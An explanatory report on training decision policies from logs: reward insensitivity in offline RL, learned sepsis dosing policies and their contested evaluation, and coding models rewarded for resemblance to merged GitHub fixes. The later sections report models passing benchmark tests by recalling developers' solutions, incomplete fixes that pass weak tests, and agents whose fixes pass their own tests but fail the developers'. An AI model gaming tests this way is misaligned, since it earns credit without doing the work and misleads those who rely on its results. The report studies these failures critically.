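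The researchers also created the bias on purpose. In 16 simulated safety tasks, they deleted every log entry that broke a safety limit and trained ordinary offline agents on the rest. ATAC kept violations within the allowed total on about half of the tasks, and the results were broadly comparable to those of methods designed for safety. On some of the circling tasks, though, violations reached almost six times the allowed total.

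### Benchmarks that don't need a reward

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) also came across this insensitivity while working on a different problem, learning a reward by asking people which of two recorded clips they preferred. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, they first checked whether the standard logs could be used to detect a bad reward. For each log, they replaced all the rewards with either zero or the log's average reward, then trained an agent with advantage-weighted regression.

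On the hopper log from one mediocre policy, the agent scored 1,152 with the true reward, 1,193 with the average reward and 964 with zeros, compared with about 18 for a random policy. The reward made a large difference in a maze where the recorded agent had travelled between random places. There the agent scored 134.6 with the true reward. With the average reward and with zeros, which carry no information, it scored 30.5 and 34.5, both below a random policy's 44.8.

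Shin and colleagues show that their algorithm reduces to behaviour cloning when all rewards are zero, so an agent with no useful reward does as well as the recorded behaviour allows. This explains these hopper results without pessimism about the long run, but it can't explain the hopper agents in the other study that scored far above cloning.

Either way, a learned reward has to be judged against an uninformative one. On the hopper log, a reward learned from comparisons between clips recovered 93.6% of the true reward's gain over a random policy, but the constant average reward recovered 104%. In a smaller maze, the learned reward recovered 93.5% and the constant one only 13%. Only the maze result is evidence that the comparisons taught the agent something. Shin and colleagues therefore ran their main tests on tasks where an uninformative reward clearly reduced performance. The comparisons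 in the hopper and maze tests came from the true reward, not from people.

### Retraining with false rewards as a test

Li and colleagues propose that anyone who trains an agent on a log should routinely train it again with zero, random and negated rewards, and measure all the agents on the true task. On the runner's log in the table, the true reward added at least 45 points, so the agent clearly learned from it. On the first hopper log, the true reward added nothing, so a high score on that log is not evidence that the algorithm is good at maximising rewards.

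They also turn the results into a measure of the log's positive bias. If J* is the best possible score and J_min the lowest score among the three agents with false rewards, the measure is

J* / (J* − J_min).

With J* set to 100, the measure is 100/8.5, or about 12, for the first hopper log and 100/59, or about 1.7, for the runner's log. It is 1 if a false reward leads to a score of zero, and infinite if even the worst false reward leads to the best possible score, as on the hopper's expert log.

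The measure depends on both the log and the algorithm, as the poor scores of conservative Q-learning with false rewards show. The results date from 2023, so a team using a newer algorithm would need to repeat the test with it. The test also requires scoring the trained agents on the true task, which is easy in a simulator. An organisation that has only a log would have to either estimate the scores by off-policy evaluation, which is unreliable for policies that the log covers poorly, or try the agents on real cases.

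Suppose a company trains an agent on its customer-service log, with customers' ratings as the reward, and the agent does well in a trial. If a second agent trained with every rating set to zero does just as well, the first agent's success is due to the recorded conversations rather than the ratings, perhaps because supervisors stepped in whenever a conversation went badly and the recording ended there. The first agent may still be good enough to use, but the company has no evidence that the ratings reflect its objective, and it shouldn't expect a better measure to change the agent's behavior much.

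Pessimism protects such a company from a bad reward only if its past decisions were sound. On the refund log, it would keep the agent refusing every large claim. Li and colleagues warn that an agent can pick up social biases from a log in the same way, and that relabelling the log with a different reward won't easily remove them. More varied data would let a correct reward affect the agent more, but would also weaken the protection against an incorrect one. With the true reward, the agent scored 101.5 on the varied hopper log, against 84.8 on the log from one mediocre policy. With the negated reward, it scored 48.1 on the varied log and 91.5 on the other.

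## Sepsis treatment: learning doses from hospital records

Researchers can test an agent trained on robot logs in a simulator, but there is no reliable simulator of a patient, so hospitals have to judge a new treatment policy from records of treatment under the old one. The best-known attempt concerns sepsis, in which an infection leads to life-threatening organ failure. Besides antibiotics, doctors in intensive care give these patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Doctors adjust the fluids and vasopressors over several days and have no agreed way to balance them.

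### How the AI Clinician learned its doses

In 2018, a team based mainly at Imperial College London published the AI Clinician, a policy for choosing these doses. In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) describe it as a proof of concept that is nowhere near ready for use on patients. The team trained it on 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other units across the United States. For each patient, they used up to 72 hours of data in four-hour steps, with 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results.

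A clustering algorithm sorted the four-hour summaries into 750 groups, and the model treats each group as a single situation, or state. Fluids and vasopressors each have five dose levels (none, plus four ranges each covering a quarter of the recorded doses), which gives 25 possible actions. The only reward is 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. For every state and action, the team counted how often patients moved to each of the other states, died or were discharged. They left out transitions seen fewer than five times so that the policy couldn't choose treatments that doctors had rarely tried.

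These counts are enough to compute a policy. Suppose 100 patients in some state received dose A, after which 60 moved to a state with a value of 50 and 40 to a state with a value of −20. With a discount of 0.99, dose A has a value of 0.99 × (0.6 × 50 − 0.4 × 20), or about 22. If 20 patients received dose B, and 15 moved to the better state and 5 to the worse one, dose B has a value of about 32, and the policy switches to B. The algorithm, policy iteration, starts with a random action for each state, computes every state's value, switches each state to its best action, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. It would still switch to B if those 20 patients did better only because they were less ill to begin with.

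The team built 500 such models from different clusterings and kept the policy with the best lower confidence limit on held-out Boston patients. In the other hospitals' records, where the outcome was death in hospital, the policy's estimated value was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid on average and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients would have received vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses were close to the recommended ones, and rose as doses moved further above or below them.

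The estimated values imply a very large improvement. If a share m of patients die and each history lasts 14 steps, about the average in the team's data, the value is roughly

0.99¹⁴ × (100 − 200m).

By this formula, a value of 56.9 corresponds to a 17% death rate, close to the 16.4% in the records. The AI Clinician's 84.5 corresponds to about 1%, or at most 8% without discounting. Better doses of two treatments seem unlikely to prevent more than half of all deaths.

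### Weights that multiply

The estimate comes from propensity weighting, which the news case applied to single decisions. Over a sequence, each patient's history gets the product of the weights from all its steps:

w = Π π(a_t | x_t) / p_t.

Here π(a_t | x_t) is the probability that the new policy would choose the recorded dose at step t, and p_t is the probability that the doctors would. If the new policy recommends exactly one dose at each step, disagreeing with the recorded dose at any step makes the whole weight zero.

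Suppose 1,000 patients need 3 decisions each, another 1,000 need 13, and doctors choose the policy's dose 70% of the time. About 343 patients in the first group will have received the policy's dose at every step (0.7³), but only about 10 in the second (0.7¹³). Each match in the first group then counts as 2.9 patients, and each match in the second counts as 103. One more death among the ten matches in the second group would add 103 deaths to the estimate.

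The AI Clinician's team used weighted importance sampling, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients. This keeps the estimate between −100 and 100 but adds some bias. If chance produced only 5 long matches in the example, the long histories would make up about a third of the estimate instead of half, and the result would mostly reflect patients with short stays. For evaluation, the team also changed the policy to pick the recommended dose 99% of the time and split the other 1% among the 24 alternatives. No history then has a weight of exactly zero, but each disagreement multiplies the weight's numerator by about 0.0004, compared with 0.99 for an agreement.

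Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, measured how much of a log is left after dropping patients whose treatment departed from the learned policy. Three of the AI Clinician's developers co-wrote the paper, and the experiments used a similar method on the same Boston database. Of 3,855 held-out patients, an average of 25 had histories that matched the learned policy throughout. Those histories lasted 3.7 steps on average, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common dose matched 167 patients.

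### The dispute over the AI Clinician

Weighting can make bad policies look good. In Gottesman and colleagues' experiments, one weighted estimator scored a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors above every alternative, including the doctors' treatment. Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the AI Clinician's own results had the same problem, with giving no drugs scoring higher than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 models.

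Komorowski and colleagues reply that the estimator evaluates the no-drug policy only on patients who received no drugs, who are the healthiest. They argue that the AI Clinician can't have benefited in the same way, because it recommends more vasopressor than doctors gave. This explains the no-drug result, but it also confirms that the estimator can rank a policy highly because the patients whose treatment matched it were healthier. The AI Clinician may have matched a healthier group in some less obvious way. Jeter and colleagues worry that when a very ill patient dies despite good care, the death lowers the doctors' score but has little effect on the score of a policy that would have treated the patient differently.

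The finding that mortality was lowest where doses matched is weaker evidence than it seems. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between recommended and actual doses, and got the same U shape for a learned policy, a policy that chose doses at random, and one that gave no treatment. For vasopressors, the three curves were indistinguishable. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a large gap mostly identifies sicker patients. The dose levels add to the effect because most recorded doses are small and a few are very large, so any recommendation below the top level is close to zero on the scale of the graph.

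Another objection is that the AI Clinician may recommend treatments doctors rarely give. Komorowski and colleagues answer that it chooses only among treatments doctors used fairly often, and that in 513 of the 750 states more than 5% of patients had received the recommended one. In the other 237 states, 5% or fewer had. A treatment with a propensity of 5% has a weight of 20, and three in a row have a weight of 8,000, so excluding the rarest treatments doesn't make the remaining recommendations easy to evaluate.

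The four-hour steps can also reverse cause and effect. Vasopressors raise blood pressure almost at once. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and a vasopressor restores it within one step, the averaged record may show normal pressure and a vasopressor dose. The agent may then learn to give the drug to patients with normal pressure. Komorowski and colleagues concede that four hours is coarse and call it a compromise with the available data.

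Jeter and colleagues say that an agent rewarded only for survival can't learn how the drugs and blood pressure are related. Their own version of the system recommended no treatment for one patient during hours of dangerously low pressure. But that version used hourly steps, a different model and only the 5,366 patients who had received both treatments, so its result is weak evidence about the original. Komorowski and colleagues don't concede that the reward should have included blood pressure, and they cite trials in which improving short-term measurements did not improve survival, or worsened it. On this point their reward seems the better choice, although the agent then has only a single number to divide among a dozen or more decisions.

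The states are unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 groups several times, changing only the random starting point of the clustering, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on just 26% of treatment choices. Komorowski and colleagues showed that their model, run with the doctors' policy, reproduces overall mortality almost exactly (22.47%, against 22.5% in the data). But this only tests the model under the doctors' policy, so the model could still be wrong about doses they seldom gave.

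### Asthma and pneumonia

A log can also make a dangerous condition look safe. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a 1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. One model learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

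Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care was so effective that their death rate fell below average. Suppose 5% of them died with this care, 20% would have died without it, and 11% of other patients died. A model trained on patients' histories but not their later care would predict a lower risk for patients with asthma (5%) than for others (11%). A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would then withdraw the care that had kept the asthma patients' risk at 5% instead of 20%.

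A test on held-out records would miss this error, as it did in the refund example. The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the researchers chose a simpler one for use on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem in the network, but they couldn't see what else it had learned.

Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate model on 14,199 of the project's patients. It adds up separate, visible contributions from each variable and from a few pairs of variables. It learned the same asthma rule, but a doctor can see the rule and set asthma's contribution to zero or make it positive. The model also rated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and they suspect the cause is the same. Someone has to recognise each bad rule to repair it, and there is much more to check in a policy with 750 states and 25 actions.

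Gottesman and colleagues noticed that policies learned from sepsis records tended to recommend minimal treatment for the patients with the worst organ failure. Nearly all such patients in the log had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm selected an option that doctors had almost never tried. The pessimistic methods used on robot logs would make that choice less likely, but they would not correct a comparison between two common doses if doctors had given the larger one to sicker patients for reasons missing from the log.

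### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as OVISS, avoids several of the AI Clinician's weaknesses by addressing a narrower question. Septic shock is the most severe form of sepsis, with persistently low blood pressure. Doctors usually begin with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may add a second one, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays low. The researchers trained an agent to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. The reward combined survival in hospital with changes in blood pressure, organ failure, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.

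The agent learned a rule for when to start vasopressin from the records of 3,608 patients at five California hospitals. The team then evaluated the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals. Doctors gave vasopressin to 31% of these patients, while the rule would have given it to 87%. The rule would also have started vasopressin while patients were on lower doses of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, against 0.37).

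For each hour, the team checked whether the doctors' decision matched the rule's, adjusting for recorded differences between patients. Matching the rule was associated with lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81). Three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate is high, were associated with higher odds of death than the doctors' own decisions, so the comparison doesn't favour every rule. The table shows how the result changed in further checks.

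| Analysis | Odds ratio for death | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main result, all outside hospitals | 0.81 | 0.73 to 0.91 |
| Adding details of the unit and hospital (Pittsburgh records) | 0.87 | 0.75 to 1.01 |
| Discount of 0.95 instead of 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.79 to 1.11 |
| Starting vasopressin for everyone after two hours | 1.10 | 0.94 to 1.30 |

The weaker result with a discount of 0.95 is a minor concern. At that rate, an outcome 120 hours away counts for only 0.2% of its full value, so late deaths have little effect on what the agent learns. The association was no longer statistically significant when the team used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight, which is more worrying because neither choice is obviously worse than the original.

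The log also has few examples of patients whose doctors did exactly what the rule recommends. For 2,362 patients, the doctors started vasopressin at some point and the rule also recommended starting it, but the two start times fell in the same hour for only 338 of them (14%).

### How strong a hidden confounder would have to be

OVISS adjusted for the severity of illness captured in the records, but the data did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, for example by draining an abscess. Nobody can tell from the log how much such omissions matter. A sensitivity analysis calculates how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to account for the result.

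The E-value does this for a single comparison. It starts from a risk ratio R, inverted if necessary so that it is above 1:

E = R + √(R(R − 1)).

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio approximates the risk ratio. Inverting 0.81 gives 1.23, so R is about 1.11 and E is 1.46, the figure that Kalimouttou and colleagues report. Suppose that delays in controlling the infection were 1.46 times as common among patients whose treatment departed from the rule, and made death 1.46 times as likely. This could bias the risk ratio by a factor of at most 1.46² / (1.46 + 1.46 − 1) = 1.11, just enough to explain the whole association. For the end of the confidence interval nearest 1, an odds ratio of 0.91, E is 1.27, so a weaker confounder could make the result statistically insignificant. Both figures seem plausible for a factor as important as controlling the infection.

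Kalimouttou and colleagues also checked whether following the rule was associated with dying in an odd-numbered or an even-numbered block of time, which a real treatment effect should not influence. They found no significant association. This makes some errors in the method less likely, but a hidden difference in severity could still affect deaths overall without favouring odd or even blocks.

*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (2020) calculates a range for the value of a whole policy instead of a single estimate. The analyst chooses a limit, Γ, on how much a hidden factor can change the odds that doctors choose a treatment for patients whose records look the same. With Γ = 2, for instance, doctors might give a drug to 59% of patients with the hidden factor and 41% of those without it. The method finds the lowest and highest values of each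 policy consistent with the log and this limit. If one policy's lowest value is above another's highest, the ranking holds for any hidden factor within the limit.

In a sepsis simulation with hidden confounding of strength 5, this method could distinguish a policy with antibiotics from one without them up to a Γ of 5.6, while a simpler bound could do so only up to 1.75. But the method assumes that the hidden factor affects only one decision. If it affected 13 decisions with Γ = 2 at each, the weight of a history could be wrong by a factor of up to 2¹³, or 8,192, and the range would usually be too wide to be useful. The assumption may suit a single early choice about antibiotics, but it suits repeated dosing less well because a doctor who can see that a patient looks worse than the chart suggests will act on this throughout the stay.

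### Other records and randomised trials

The results for the AI Clinician and OVISS come entirely from records, and analyses of different records have reached different conclusions about vasopressin. A 2025 analysis of large public databases found no association between vasopressin timing and mortality after adjusting for severity, and SCCM's *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* concludes that the severity of shock matters more than any fixed time limit. CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* quotes critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah's warning that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians.

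A small study, *Real-World Adherence to Vasopressin Use in Septic Shock* (de Nadal, November 2026), followed 155 patients at a hospital whose protocol was to add vasopressin only once norepinephrine reached 0.25 micrograms per kilogram per minute. In-hospital mortality was 30.6% when doctors followed the protocol and 52.6% when they didn't. This may seem to contradict OVISS, whose rule would start vasopressin at a lower median dose of norepinephrine.

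But the reported percentages imply that only 19 of the 57 departures from the protocol were early starts. In the other 38, doctors withheld vasopressin after norepinephrine had passed the threshold, which would probably also be a mistake by OVISS's standard. The comparison also favours the protocol, because about 63 of the 98 patients treated by it apparently never needed enough norepinephrine to qualify for vasopressin, so they were probably less ill. The association remained after adjustment for recorded severity, but de Nadal warns that confounding could still explain it.

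Randomised trials rule out such confounding. Earlier trials of vasopressin in sepsis found no significant reduction in mortality, according to The Bottom Line's *OVISS*. A newer cluster-crossover trial, VASSPR, compares a lower and a higher norepinephrine threshold for adding vasopressin. Whole groups of patients receive one strategy, and the groups later switch to the other. The lower threshold is 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, according to the University of Aberdeen's listing. CASPER, a 300-patient pilot at the Cleveland Clinic, was recruiting in March 2026, according to DecenTrialz's *Early Versus Late Adjunctive Vasopressin in Septic Shock*. It uses software in the electronic health record to assign patients to early or standard vasopressin, and mainly tests whether the two groups then start the drug at different times.

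Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reported in November that earlier use of vasopressin does not lower mortality in septic shock. This counts against the simplest reading of OVISS, that doctors should generally start sooner, but it doesn't refute the learned rule, which picks a time for each patient. OVISS also found no benefit from starting everyone after two hours.

Randomised trials have also indirectly tested the AI Clinician's approach, which generally recommended less fluid and more vasopressor. The largest trial before 2026 of restricting fluids in early septic shock stopped early for futility and found no reduction in deaths. ARISE FLUIDS, a newer trial appraised by Morgenstern (2026), compared restricted fluids and early vasopressors with larger volumes of fluid. Like the vasopressin trials, it compared treatment strategies and did not test doses that a learned policy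 chose for each patient.

Newer research on learned policies still relies on records or written cases. In *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) applied conservative Q-learning to steroid doses, training on one hospital database and validating on another. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) tested how AI advice changed critical care physicians' decisions on sample cases, using expert ratings to score the decisions. It did not measure patient survival.

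To test the OVISS rule directly, researchers could show its recommendations to the doctors of a randomly chosen half of patients and compare deaths between the halves. If the odds ratio of 0.81 is the rule's true effect, following the rule would reduce mortality from about 41% to 36% in hospitals like those in the study. A trial would need roughly 1,500 patients in each half for an 80% chance of detecting that difference, and more if doctors often ignored the advice.

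## Merged code changes: rewarding likeness to the developer's fix

A software team can test a proposed bug fix by running it on a spare computer, whereas a hospital can't safely try out a learned dose. Records of past fixes are also plentiful. Developers keep a large amount of open-source code on GitHub, a website where users report bugs ("issues") and anyone can propose a change to the code (a "pull request"). If a project's maintainers accept the change, they merge it into the program.

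Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, trained a language model on merged code changes. They rewarded the model for writing a fix that resembled the one the maintainers had merged, and they did not run any of its fixes during training. This is a decision-matching reward, but it gives partial credit for a partial match.

### From GitHub history to training problems

The team, most of them at Meta, collected GitHub's public activity from January 2015 to August 2024 and copied 4.6 million repositories, each with a project's files and history. They kept only merged pull requests and combined each one with its discussion, any issue it mentioned and the code before the change. This produced 24 million records, of which about 11 million remained after the team removed changes that were made by bots, were empty or very large, or did little besides update version numbers. For reinforcement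 learning, they selected pull requests that changed program files and were linked to an issue describing a bug.

Each training problem consists of a situation (the issue and the full contents of the relevant files before the fix) and a recorded action (the fix). It includes no outcome. A merge shows that the maintainers accepted the fix, but not that it worked.

The model reads the issue and the files, reasons about the cause and writes its edits. If the edits are malformed, the reward is −1. Otherwise it is a similarity score from a standard Python function, which finds matching blocks of text in the two fixes and computes

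2M / T,

where M is the number of characters in the matching blocks and T is the total number of characters in both fixes. The score is 1 for identical text and 0 if nothing matches.

### How GRPO uses a group of scored answers

The training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to the same problem, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward r with the rest of the group:

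A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes answers with a positive A, called the advantage, more likely and answers with a negative A less likely.

Suppose four answers receive rewards of −1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9. The mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 0.71, so the advantages are −1.62, 0.07, 0.49 and 1.06. The answer with reward 0.2 becomes slightly more likely, but only because a malformed answer pulled the average down. Later in training, when the model has learned the format, a group might receive 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, which gives advantages of −1.18, −0.39, 0 and 1.57. Now the answer with reward 0.2 becomes much less likely. If all four answers receive the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

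The full objective, averaged over the group, is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A) − β·KL.

Here ρ is the answer's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Clipping stops the objective from improving once a good answer is 1 + ε times as likely as it was under the earlier policy, which discourages large policy changes. KL measures how far the policy has drifted from the original model, and β sets how heavily that drift is penalized.

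Wei and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 32 problems per step for 1,600 steps, about 820,000 answers in total. Because the model wrote these answers itself, the team knew their exact probabilities and, unlike the sepsis researchers, didn't have to estimate propensities. Every word of an answer gets the same advantage, which is a bigger drawback in long coding sessions than in a single fix.

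### Results in 2025

Wei and colleagues mainly evaluated the model on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-reviewed issues from 12 Python projects. A fix counts as successful if it passes both the tests that came with the developer's fix and the project's existing tests. The model doesn't see these tests, and the training data excluded all 12 projects.

Their model, built on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, solved 41.0% of the issues, the best reported result as of February 2025 for a model with fewer than 100 billion parameters. The team generated 500 candidate fixes for each issue and chose one partly by running tests that the model had written. The score therefore doesn't measure single attempts, and running code helped raise it even though it played no part in training.

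A simpler comparison tested only the model's repair skill by giving it the files that needed changing. The model scored 34.8%, while a version trained by supervised learning scored 29.6%. The supervised version trained on the same pull requests, with reasoning and edits that the original Llama model had generated from them, plus some general data.

A third version, trained by reinforcement learning with credit only for exact matches, scored 29.0%. This may be because GRPO learns by comparing the rewards of answers within a group. Two programmers rarely write a fix in exactly the same way unless it is very short, so in most groups no answer would match the developer's fix. All the well-formed answers would then earn the same reward, and the model would learn little except the format. With a similarity score, a group nearly always has a best and a worst answer.

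The model trained on similarity also improved on five kinds of task outside its training data, including mathematics, predicting what code does and general language understanding. The supervised version got worse on these tasks on average.

The model therefore learned something useful from being rewarded for likeness to the merged fix. To write text close to that fix, it first has to find the faulty lines in several complete files, and it can't copy the answer from anywhere. Most merged fixes presumably work, so making the model's output more like them usually brings it closer to a working fix.

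### Two correct fixes with different scores

The similarity score can still rank a wrong fix above a right one. Suppose a function averages the prices in a shopping basket and crashes when the basket is empty. The developer fixed this by adding a check before the division, followed by a line that returns 0. The table compares three versions of the check.

| Check | Effect | Similarity to the recorded check |
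| --- | --- | --- |
| `if not items:` | Correct (the recorded fix) | 1.00 |
| `if len(items) == 0:` | Correct | 0.63 |
| `if items:` | Returns 0 for every basket with something in it and still crashes on an empty one | 0.82 |

The second check does the same thing as the first, but only 10 characters match, which gives a score of 2 × 10 / (13 + 19) = 0.63. All 9 characters of the third check appear in the recorded one, which gives 2 × 9 / (13 + 9) = 0.82. Including the line that returns 0 raises the two scores to 0.79 and 0.92 but doesn't change their order. If a GRPO group contained only these two answers, training would make the wrong one more likely.

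Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their reward compares text rather than meaning, and that this may discourage the model from exploring other solutions that work equally well.

They also found that because each problem at first included only the files the developer had changed, the model learned to edit every file it was shown and couldn't cope with irrelevant ones. The similarity reward could not correct this, because editing every file was always right in training. The team asked another language model to name relevant files that each pull request had left unchanged, and added those to the problems. As with the driving clones, the remedy was to add cases in which the shortcut is wrong.

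### How often working fixes differ from the developer's

*Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents through the Lens of Traceability* (Ceka, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) compared developers' fixes with those of five repair agents on SWE-bench Verified. The agents ran on two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A newer model sorted each successful fix by its structural similarity to the developer's. Two people checked 50 of its judgments and mostly agreed.

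Depending on the agent and model, 43% to 68% of the successful fixes were structurally different from the developer's. Only 6.5% to 27.1% were the same apart from layout and comments. The share of structurally different fixes rose with issue difficulty, so a similarity reward would be least reliable on hard problems, where a model has the most to learn.

Developers would not welcome some of these differences. The agent OpenHands, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, changed 474 lines per issue on average, while developers changed 39. In one case, a developer solved the problem in 7 lines, while an agent used 53, with layers of fallback code. Both versions might pass the tests, but the longer one is harder to read and maintain. A reward for likeness to the developer's fix discourages this extra code, while a reward only for passing tests does not. But a likeness reward can't distinguish unnecessary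 code from a good idea that the developer didn't have.

### Comparing meaning instead of text

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA tried to keep the convenience of the recorded fix while also giving credit to fixes written differently. They asked a 72-billion-parameter coding model whether a proposed fix was similar in meaning to the developer's, and used the probability of "yes" as the reward. An exact match earned 1, leaving the code unchanged earned 0, and an unreadable answer earned −1.

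They compared this reward with textual similarity, starting from the same 14-billion-parameter model each time. They also tried setting any score below 0.5 to zero. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved, averaged over four attempts per issue.

| Training reward | Given the files to repair | Given four files found by search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 41.7% | 38.8% |
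| Textual similarity | 42.6% | 41.2% |
| Textual similarity, low scores set to zero | 42.8% | 41.6% |
| Similarity in meaning | 43.0% | 42.3% |
| Similarity in meaning, low scores set to zero | 42.9% | 42.1% |

Similarity in meaning performed slightly better. The 0.4-point gap in the first column amounts to two issues out of 500, and even the 1.1-point gap in the second could be partly chance. Removing low scores helped slightly with textual similarity but not with meaning. Wang and colleagues conclude that a textual score below 0.5 is unreliable, while a low score for meaning is still informative.

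A judge that compares meaning would probably give full credit to `len(items) == 0`. It might give less credit to a fix that stops empty baskets from reaching the function, because that solves the same problem in a different way. Answers are still scored against the recorded fix, and the judge's mistakes now affect the reward too.

### Rewards from running tests

Running the code makes it possible to judge a fix without comparing it to the developer's. In *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than 50 papers. For resolving issues, they recommend using test results as the main reward whenever a project has tests, and similarity to the developer's fix only as a supplement.

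Running tests to check fixes is hard to do at scale because each project needs its own sealed environment with the right versions of its dependencies, and every attempt in every group needs a separate run. Wang and colleagues say that this had limited earlier work to about 10,000 training problems, and give it as their reason for using similarity. They did use tests for competition-style programming problems, which are short and self-contained. Even for these, checking one batch of 1,024 answers took almost 20 minutes, which fell to 7 minutes when they ran the checks in parallel with other work.

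DeepSWE, a model with 32 billion parameters, is an example of the alternative. According to Together AI, it could search a repository, edit files and run commands before submitting its solution, and it was rewarded only at the end of the attempt. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSWE solved 42.2% of SWE-bench Verified, while their own finished 14-billion-parameter model solved 43.1% after training on similarity in meaning. These scores don't show that similarity is as good as tests, because the two models had different starting points and training data, and DeepSWE worked as an agent while Wang and colleagues' model followed a fixed sequence of steps. Their model had also been through several earlier stages of reinforcement learning, and the similarity stage added only 3.5 points.

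### Tests as records of what developers checked

The record also includes tests. When developers fix a bug, they usually write a few tests for their fix, and projects such as SWE-bench use those tests to judge every other solution. A correct solution can then fail because it differs from the developer's in a detail that the tests happen to depend on.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives the example of an issue in which a diagram tool needed to recognise Python's type hints. The developer's solution added a function called `get_annotation`, which the tests import by name. That name doesn't appear in the issue, so a model that solves the problem with a differently named function fails the tests.

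OpenAI had engineers examine 138 of the 500 issues, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out, often because the developer had fixed several things at once. The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark because the 138 issues weren't a random sample, but at least 16% of the 500 issues were flawed.

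Some models passed such tests because they remembered the developer's solution. The tests for one issue required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue's description did not ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Given hints, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce some of the original fixes, including a developer's comment in one case. Tests can therefore reward a model for knowing the recorded fix, even though they don't compare its answer with that fix.

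OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Some tests were too strict and others too weak. In 9.4% of the tasks, engineers named weak test coverage, which lets an incomplete solution pass, as the most common problem. By then the best models' scores on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

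Ceka and colleagues found a related weakness in tests that agents write for themselves. Depending on the language model, 17% to 26% of SWE-agent's fixes passed its own test for the bug but failed the developers' tests. For Agentless, which follows a fixed procedure, the figure was 4% to 5%. All five agents also did worse on issues with two to five tests of the fix than on those with at most one, although the two groups were about equally difficult. Ceka and colleagues take this as a sign that extra tests catch superficial fixes. Another possible reason, suggested by OpenAI's audits, is that each extra test gives a correct fix one more chance to fail over a detail.

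Overly strict tests and weak tests affect training differently. If a test is so strict that all 16 answers in a GRPO group fail, the advantages are zero and only computing time is wasted. If one answer passes because it happens to use the developer's function name, it gets a large advantage, and the model learns to guess the developer's names. A weak test can do more harm. An incomplete fix that passes gets the same reward as a complete one, and because it is usually easier to write, it will probably appear and be reinforced more often.

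Training sets may well have more of these flaws than the benchmarks. According to Ceka and colleagues, the reviewers who created SWE-bench Verified discarded 68.3% of the candidate tasks for reasons such as invalid tests and vague descriptions. One of the training sets that Wang and colleagues used came from the same process without the human review.

### What coding agents trained on in late 2026

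By late 2026, several research teams were using GitHub mainly as a source of programs to build tests around. *CodeMidas* (2026) starts from source code alone, without issues or pull requests, and uses AI to write both the tasks and the tests. Training the language model MiMo-V2.5 on the resulting 5,545 tasks with GRPO improved the model's results on five benchmarks. To check the tasks, the team had agents try to find leaked answers, and reviewed solutions to see whether the tests judged them correctly. They kept only tasks with both successful and failed attempts, because GRPO can learn only from those.

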